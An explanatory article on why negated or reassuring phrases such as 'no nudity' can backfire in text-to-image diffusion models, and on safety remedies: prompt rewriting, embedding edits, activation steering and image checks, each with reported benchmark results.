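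Naming a garment might work differently from naming the body. "Wearing a gray suit" describes the clothing more specifically than "body covered", and the word "body" may itself bring up nudity. Sariyildiz and colleagues' "sarong" shows that a garment's name isn't always enough, perhaps because photos of people in sarongs often show a lot of skin. A test should therefore compare several garments, as well as phrases with and without the word "body".

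### What "safe for work" may have meant in training

The phrase "safe for work" is part of "not safe for work", a common warning on explicit material. CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector, so it may do the same with these two phrases.

Suppose 1,000 training captions contain "safe for work", 800 of them as part of "not safe for work". Nudity appears in 60% of the pictures with those 800 captions and in 5% of the other 200. A model that takes "not" into account would associate "safe for work" with nudity in 5% of cases, while a model that ignores "not" would combine the two groups and associate the phrase with nudity in 49% of cases (480 + 10 = 490 of 1,000 pictures). These numbers are invented, and the real proportions seem not to have been published.

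A safety label could be risky even for a model that interprets "not" perfectly. People rarely caption a photo of a bowl of fruit "safe for work", because nobody would expect otherwise. They have more reason to use the label where explicit pictures are common, or under a picture that is nearly explicit. If 1% of all training pictures contain nudity, the 5% rate among correctly labeled pictures in the example is still five times the average. The label would then correctly indicate that a picture comes from a riskier group.

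Schramowski and colleagues found this kind of link for other words. For each of their phrases combining a country with "body", they retrieved the 100 training images that CLIP placed closest. On average, 22% showed nudity, but for "Japanese body" it was more than 90%, and Japan also had the highest rate in the generated pictures. Someone could test "safe for work" the same way, by retrieving the nearest training images and counting how many are explicit. That would be a simple first check, although a link in the captions wouldn't prove that the phrase changes the generated pictures.

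Two further comparisons could separate the explanations. If the shared words cause the effect, "safe for work" should raise the rate but a paraphrase such as "suitable for an office" shouldn't, and an encoder that handles "not" better should reduce the effect. If the effect comes from where people use such labels, a better encoder won't help much. Captions written by a program should help, since a program that describes a picture is unlikely to add a label that reflects the website it came from. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on synthetic images, many with captions from a language model, and released the models to researchers. Testing them could show whether the phrase is harmless without web captions, although their text encoders still learned from web data.

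### Does safety tuning miss mild wording?

The claim about safety-tuned models rests on the idea that tuning against explicit words, such as "nudity", leaves milder wording unaffected. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) partly tests this. It uses the same kind of country prompts as Schramowski and colleagues to compare plain Stable Diffusion with two versions of ESD and with its own method, SDD, which trains the model to make the same prediction for an unwanted word as for an empty prompt.

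They tuned the models once against nudity alone and once against the 20 unsafe concepts from Safe Latent Diffusion. They report ESD-u results only for the nudity tuning.

| Model | Nudity after tuning against nudity alone | Nudity after tuning against 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion, no tuning | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ESD-u | 43.3% | – |
| ESD-x | 14.3% | 47.4% |
| SDD | 1.7% | 12.6% |

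If tuning affected only the words it targeted, all these rates would have stayed near 74%. Every one fell, though by very different amounts, so the idea is wrong as a general rule. It is partly right for ESD-u, which left nudity in more than two images out of five. Tuning against the longer list also gave less protection from nudity, possibly because the training had to cover so many other things. (The 74% baseline isn't comparable with Schramowski and colleagues' 35%, which counted only exposed genitalia.)

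"Body" may also be an easy case because it is related to "nudity", so a change to how the model handles one could easily carry over to the other. A phrase with a more distant meaning might benefit less. Filtering the training images avoids this dependence on particular words. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, produced nudity in 12% of the pictures for the country prompts, compared with 36% for version 1.4. The two versions also have different text encoders, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

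Even if tuning missed mild wording completely, the tuned model would only draw what the original draws for the same prompt, which isn't a backfire. Safe framing would backfire because of the tuning only if the added phrase weakened the tuning's effect on the rest of the prompt. That is possible, because the encoder's vectors for one word can depend on other words in the prompt, and tuning that works for one combination may work less well for another. But Kim and colleagues didn't add reassuring words to any prompt, so their results don't show this happening.

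### How to test the claim

A direct test would run the same prompts with and without safe framing on both the original model and a safety-tuned copy. The three results below are invented and show the share of images with nudity.

| Model | Original prompt | With "fully clothed" | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 20% | helps |
| After tuning with method A | 5% | 3% | helps |
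| After tuning with method B | 5% | 8% | backfires |

Only the result for method B would support the claim about safety-tuned models, because the phrase helps before tuning and backfires afterwards. Without the first row, the same rise could mean that the phrase backfires on every model. The model tuned with method B would still be much safer than the original, at 8% compared with 20%, so it would be sensible to drop the phrase and keep the tuning.

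Adding any words to a prompt changes the picture somewhat, so the test also needs a phrase of similar length that has nothing to do with safety, such as "in high resolution". If that phrase raised the rate of nudity as much as "fully clothed" did, the safe meaning of "fully clothed" wouldn't be the cause. The test should also separate prompts with people from prompts without them, because an average over both could hide a backfire in one group.

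An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 8% would require about 1,050 images for each version of the prompt. On ordinary prompts, where the starting rate is near 1%, detecting an increase to 2% would require about 2,300. People would also have to check the flagged images, because clothing words are likely to produce more swimwear, which NudeNet can mistake for nudity.

The researchers would also need to turn off prompt rewriting, since a rewriter might replace "safe for work" with a description of a business suit.

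## Ways to exclude content that work better than naming it

A prompt rewriter that replaces "safe for work" with "wearing a business suit" would help someone who just wants a harmless picture, though it would spoil an experiment testing the original phrase. The new wording gives the generator something to draw and removes a phrase that might backfire. Other remedies leave the phrase in the prompt and correct its effect later. Remedies that act later usually require more access to the generator.

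| Where the remedy acts | What it does | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Describes what should be there | Anyone | A little thought |
| Before the text encoder | A language model rewrites the prompt | Operators, and users with a chatbot | An extra model call |
| The prompt's vectors | A program edits them or adds new ones | Anyone running an open-weight model | Training a classifier or generating extra prompts |
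| The image network | A program changes its internal values | Anyone running an open-weight model | Fitting a correction for each concept or processing a second prompt |
| The picture | A program inspects it | Mostly operators | Extra time and some false alarms |

### Describing what should be there

Hwang and colleagues tried two ways to reword prompts such as "draw wisdom without shoe" on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They borrowed both from therapy for unwanted thoughts. One adds a dictionary definition of the abstract word, in this case "wisdom". The other names something else to draw, so the prompt might become "draw wisdom, include book, instead of shoe".

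| Form of the prompt | Unwanted object absent |
|---|---|
| "draw wisdom without shoe" | 24.46% |
| The same, with a definition of wisdom | 34.93% |
| "draw wisdom, include book, instead of shoe" | 48.22% |

The second rewording roughly doubled the success rate, but the object still appeared in about half of the pictures. The definition probably helped less because experience and good judgment are as hard to draw as wisdom.

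Both rewordings still contain the word "shoe". The researchers didn't test "draw wisdom, include book", which leaves the shoe out and would probably have worked much better. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, objects that didn't belong in the scene never appeared once a rewriter had removed their names.

Most companies that offer image generators now advise users to describe what they want. According to Midjourney's *Prompt Basics*, a prompt for a party with "no cake" might still produce a cake. Users can put exclusions in a separate "--no" parameter, and Midjourney's *No* gives fruit and trees as examples. In an older version of its documentation, Midjourney wrote that asking for a still life "without any fruit" makes fruit more likely. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the same claim about a fruit basket "with no bananas" and recommends entering "bananas" as a negative prompt,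 without the "no".

Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* also recommends positive descriptions, but its example doesn't quite follow the advice. It replaces "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic", which still names traffic. Another Google Cloud guide has a better example, just "empty street".

FLUX.2 doesn't support negative prompts, so Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* suggests "empty street, deserted scene" instead of "no people". The newer FLUX 3 Image has no negative prompt field either. If something unwanted keeps appearing, Black Forest Labs advises users to describe what should fill that space, early in the prompt and with details such as material and color. Users can still write "Remove the cat from the sofa" when editing an existing picture, because the cat is already in it.

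OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, by contrast, recommends stating exclusions such as unwanted text, logos or watermarks, and one of its sample prompts ends with "No extra text, no watermarks, no unrelated logos." The *Gpt-image-1.5 Prompting Guide* gives similar advice for the older model.

None of this advice comes with measurements, but it broadly fits what researchers have measured. Explicit exclusions worked well in GPT-Image-1.5 and backfired in open-weight models, including an earlier version of FLUX. The negation studies didn't cover GPT-Image-2.6 or FLUX 3 Image. A prompt with "no logos" may therefore work in one product and backfire in another, so it makes sense to follow the guide for the generator in use.

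### Rewriting the prompt before generation

An operator can't expect every user to read a prompting guide, but can have a language model rewrite users' prompts. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* tested this with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the model to make the smallest possible edits and never to mention any term on a prohibited list.

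This table shows the share of pictures in which NudeNet found an exposed body part, which could be as harmless as a foot.

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With rewriting | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 9.7% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| P4D | 72.8% | 64.6% | 44.8% | 23.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 62.0% | 25.3% | 54.4% | 15.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 48.4% | 30.1% | 23.0% | 12.9% |
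| UnlearnDiffAtk | 57.0% | 40.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% |

Rewriting reduced the rate in all ten comparisons, but by less than half on P4D with the older generator. A rewriter can remove only what it recognizes in the text. The last four sets come from programs that searched for wording that produces nudity, and that wording may not look explicit to a language model.

The researchers also used rewriting to keep cartoon characters out of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some prompts described a character without naming it, for example as a famous mouse from an old American animation. The prohibited character was recognizable in 83.5% of pictures without rewriting and in 8.5% with it. However, recognition of allowed characters also fell, from 84.1% to 63.7%, apparently because the rewriter changed prompts it should have left alone.

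The instructions also conflict when a prompt contains "no nudity". The rewriter must return a prompt unchanged if it doesn't request or imply prohibited content, which would keep the phrase, but it must also avoid any mention of the prohibited terms, which would mean removing it. The tests used prompts meant to produce nudity, so they don't show which rule the rewriter follows in this case. An operator could avoid the conflict by telling the rewriter to delete phrases that exclude prohibited content as well as those that request it.

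The following example, which is invented and untested, goes further than deletion.

| Step | Prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "a woman resting on a hotel bed after a swim, no nudity" | The phrase names what the user doesn't want |
| Delete the exclusion | "a woman resting on a hotel bed after a swim" | The word "nudity" can no longer influence the picture |
| Describe the clothes | "a woman in a gray wool sweater and jeans, resting on a hotel bed after a swim" | The generator has something specific to draw |
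| Change details that suggest bare skin | "a woman with wet hair in a gray wool sweater and jeans, resting on a hotel bed" | "After a swim" suggests a swimsuit or a towel |

If a prompt doesn't include people, such as "a hotel room, no nudity", the rewriter should only delete the exclusion, because describing clothes could add a person to the image. The rewriter in the study would do this anyway, since it is instructed not to add details.

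### Editing or adding vectors

A program can also change a prompt after the text encoder has turned it into vectors. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* describes two versions of this method, called PromptSan. Both use a small classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt's vectors represent harmful content.

The first version edits the prompt. If C is too high, the program calculates a loss:

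L = −log(1 − C)

The loss is 2.3 when C is 0.9 and 0.1 when C is 0.1. The program finds the 10% of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) whose vectors affect the loss most. It then slightly changes only those vectors to reduce the loss.

The second version adds a suffix of 20 initially random vectors to the prompt. During training, the program adds them to harmful prompts, generates pictures and uses an image classifier to find which ten vectors matter most. It adjusts those ten until the text classifier scores the whole prompt as safer, then repeats the process.

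A person who adds "fully clothed" chooses the words for their meaning and hopes the generator responds as intended. PromptSan instead uses training to find a suffix based on its measured effect on the classifiers, and the resulting vectors needn't correspond to any words. It adds the suffix only when the text classifier flags the prompt, so an image of an ordinary hotel room should stay the same. But a harmful prompt that the classifier misses gets no protection.

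The researchers counted exposed body parts in pictures from the I2P prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Safeguard | Exposed body parts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 659 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 369 |
| ESD-u | 79 |
| PromptSan, edited vectors | 43 |
| PromptSan, suffix | 38 |
| PromptSan, edit first and then add the suffix | 47 |
| PromptSan, add the suffix first and then edit | 201 |

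Each version worked well alone, with little apparent effect on pictures for harmless captions. Combining them didn't help. When the suffix came first, adding the editing step raised detections from 38 to 201. The researchers suspect that the suffix misled the text classifier about the original prompt, so the program edited the prompt badly. A phrase such as "safe for work" could conceivably mislead a text classifier the same way, although these results come from learned vectors.

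The comparison doesn't include a human-written suffix, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on the training. Introducing the changes after about 20 of 100 steps worked best. Starting at the first step removed some fine detail, and waiting until 40 steps had passed left nudity in the picture.

### Correcting a prompt that contains "without"

PromptSan targets harmful prompts in general, while DeRO, which Park and colleagues developed for problems like the bakery without bread, corrects the vectors of one particular negated prompt. For "a shoe without laces", a language model first writes two sets of descriptions. One set describes what the picture should show, such as a slip-on shoe with a seamless upper, and the other describes what it shouldn't, such as a sneaker with tied laces.

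The program then finds the main direction that the vectors in each set share. With x as the negated prompt's vector, P_S(x) is the part of x that lies along the wanted direction and P_B(x) the part along the unwanted one. The corrected vector is

x̂ = [P_S(x) − P_B(P_S(x))] + P_S(x − P_B(x))

The first part keeps what matches the wanted descriptions and then removes the unwanted direction. The second part reverses these steps to recover style that the first may have lost.

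In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first measuring bakery features and the second measuring bread. The wanted direction is (1, 0), the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder gives (1, 1) for "a bakery without bread". The first part of the formula gives (0.64, −0.48) and the second gives (0.16, 0), which add up to a corrected vector of (0.80, −0.48). The bakery value falls only from 1 to 0.80, while the amount along the unwanted direction falls from 1.4 to about 0.1.

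Park and colleagues tested DeRO on four generators. They used an automatic scorer to check each picture against a set of questions, and a score of 1 means the picture passed them all.

| Generator | All negated prompts | With DeRO | Prompts with "without" | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 | 0.166 | 0.458 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 | 0.250 | 0.372 |
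| SDXL | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 | 0.250 | 0.667 |

DeRO raised the average score in every generator, though the gain in SDXL was small. Normalized Attention Guidance, which uses a negative prompt, scored 0.826 on FLUX.1, almost as high as DeRO. DeRO also lowered FLUX.1's score for one kind of negation, "missing", from 0.845 to 0.765.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation for the gains. Park and colleagues got the best results with only one direction from each set, so the corrected vector is always a mixture of those two directions, and much of its content must come from the language model's descriptions. Their main comparison doesn't include the obvious alternative of giving the generator "a slip-on shoe with a seamless upper" as an ordinary prompt. That might provide much of the benefit without any changes to the vectors.

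### Steering the image network

Activation steering acts later still, by changing the numbers that pass between a network's layers. These numbers are called activations. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, by researchers at Apple, introduced a version called Linear-AcT. To remove a pink elephant, the program runs the generator on captions with and without a request for one and records the values of each activation. It sorts the two lists and fits a straight line that turns the values with an elephant into the values without one:

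T(a) = ωa + β

a′ = (1 − λ) · a + λ · T(a)

Here a is the original activation, ω and β describe the line, and λ sets the strength from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full correction).

Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4 and 6 with an elephant and 1, 2 and 3 without one. The line that maps the first set to the second is T(a) = 0.5a, so a value of 6 becomes 3 at full strength and 4.5 at half strength. A simpler method would subtract the difference between the two averages, which is 2, and turn 6 into 4. But 4 never occurred without an elephant, and unfamiliar values can damage the picture.

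The researchers fitted the corrections on 2,048 captions and tested them on another 512, to which they added phrases such as "without a pink elephant". They also tested a white bear and a gorilla. In both SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, Linear-AcT made the unwanted animal rarer and preserved more of the scene than a competing steering method. They fitted the corrections on prompts that asked for the animal, but the corrections also worked on prompts that excluded it, which is further evidence that these networks respond similarly to both kinds of prompt.

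The same paper includes the picture of a banana and cheese in which an elephant appeared despite a negative prompt. Its experiments used a distilled four-step version of SDXL, and such versions normally ignore negative prompts. If the picture came from that version, it is weak evidence against using negative prompts in the full model.

Linear-AcT adds almost no time to image generation, because the program can merge the corrections into the network's existing layers. But it needs a separate fit for each concept, so it suits an operator with a fixed list of concepts to exclude better than a user who wants to remove a lamp from one picture.

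Value Sign Flip, Guo and Du's method for few-step models, accepts any negative prompt without a separate fit. Its sign reversal takes place in this attention formula:

Z = softmax(Q · [K₊, K₋]ᵀ / √d) · [V₊, −αV₋]

Each patch of the picture has a query (Q). Each word has a key (K), which determines how well it matches the patch, and a value (V), which determines what it contributes. The signs + and − mark the main and negative prompts, d is the length of a key, and α sets the strength of the negative prompt. The softmax function turns the matches into attention weights that add up to 1. If α is 2, a patch with an attention weight of 0.4 for the word "wheels" loses 0.8 times the word's value, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 times the value.

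The keys must keep their sign because the model uses them to locate the wheels. When Guo and Du reversed the whole vector, including the keys, the negative prompt had almost no effect.

They compared the method with other systems on prompts that exclude an essential part of the subject:

| System | Unwanted part absent | Main subject present | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Sign Flip, stronger settings | 54.5% | 87% | 3 seconds |
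| Generate the picture, then edit the part out | 48.8% | 87.5% | 55 seconds |
| Nano Banana | 49.8% | 98.5% | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 97.8% | 47 seconds |

Value Sign Flip did slightly better than generating an image and then editing it, and took a small fraction of the time. GPT-4o did best but still drew the unwanted part in about three pictures out of ten. A vision-language model judged these pictures. When people checked 20 images per method, the gentler settings of Value Sign Flip had removed the part in 55% of them, and the stronger version of Normalized Attention Guidance in 25%.

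### Checking the picture

Checking the picture can catch nudity that checking the prompt would miss. A harmless prompt such as "a woman in a gray sweater" can still produce nudity through a learned association or an extra person in the background, and other prompts can ask for it in wording that no text filter recognizes.

The program can run the check while the picture is still forming, because it can estimate the finished picture at any step. In the test-time scaling paper, CLIP compares this estimate with the word "nudity". If they are too similar, the program adjusts the prompt's vectors and starts again from the same noise. On the P4D prompts, where rewriting had reduced detections only from 72.8% to 64.6%, this method reduced them to 5.4%. The word "nudity" does no harm because the program uses it only to recognize nudity and never passes it to the generator. Harmless captions took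 just under two seconds per picture regardless of how many retries the program allowed, while P4D prompts took up to seven seconds.

Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model to inspect the image estimate at ten of the 50 steps. The model lists any unsafe content it detects, such as "buttocks", and the program uses those words as the negative prompt until the next inspection. The table shows the share of P4D pictures with nudity and the FID for 100 harmless captions (lower is better).

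| Safeguard | Nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt, strength 15 | 5.3% | 136.1 |
| Negative prompt based on inspection, strength 15 | 22.5% | 12.9 |
| Negative prompt based on inspection, strength 25 | 8.6% | 15.1 |

FID is unreliable with only 100 pictures, but this gap is very large. The fixed prompt removed more nudity, but inspection did far less damage to pictures that needed no correction. Inspection also increased the time per picture from 8 to about 30 seconds. The program drops a word from the negative prompt once the content disappears, and Ban and colleagues found that withdrawing a negative prompt triggered reverse activation. If that happened here, it was too rare to cancel the benefit.

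Checking the finished picture is simpler and works with any generator, but it catches only what the detector recognizes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the detector NudeNet found about 57% of nude images. If 50 of 1,000 pictures contain nudity, a detector with that rate would miss about 22. If better wording first reduces the 50 to 20, it would miss about 9.
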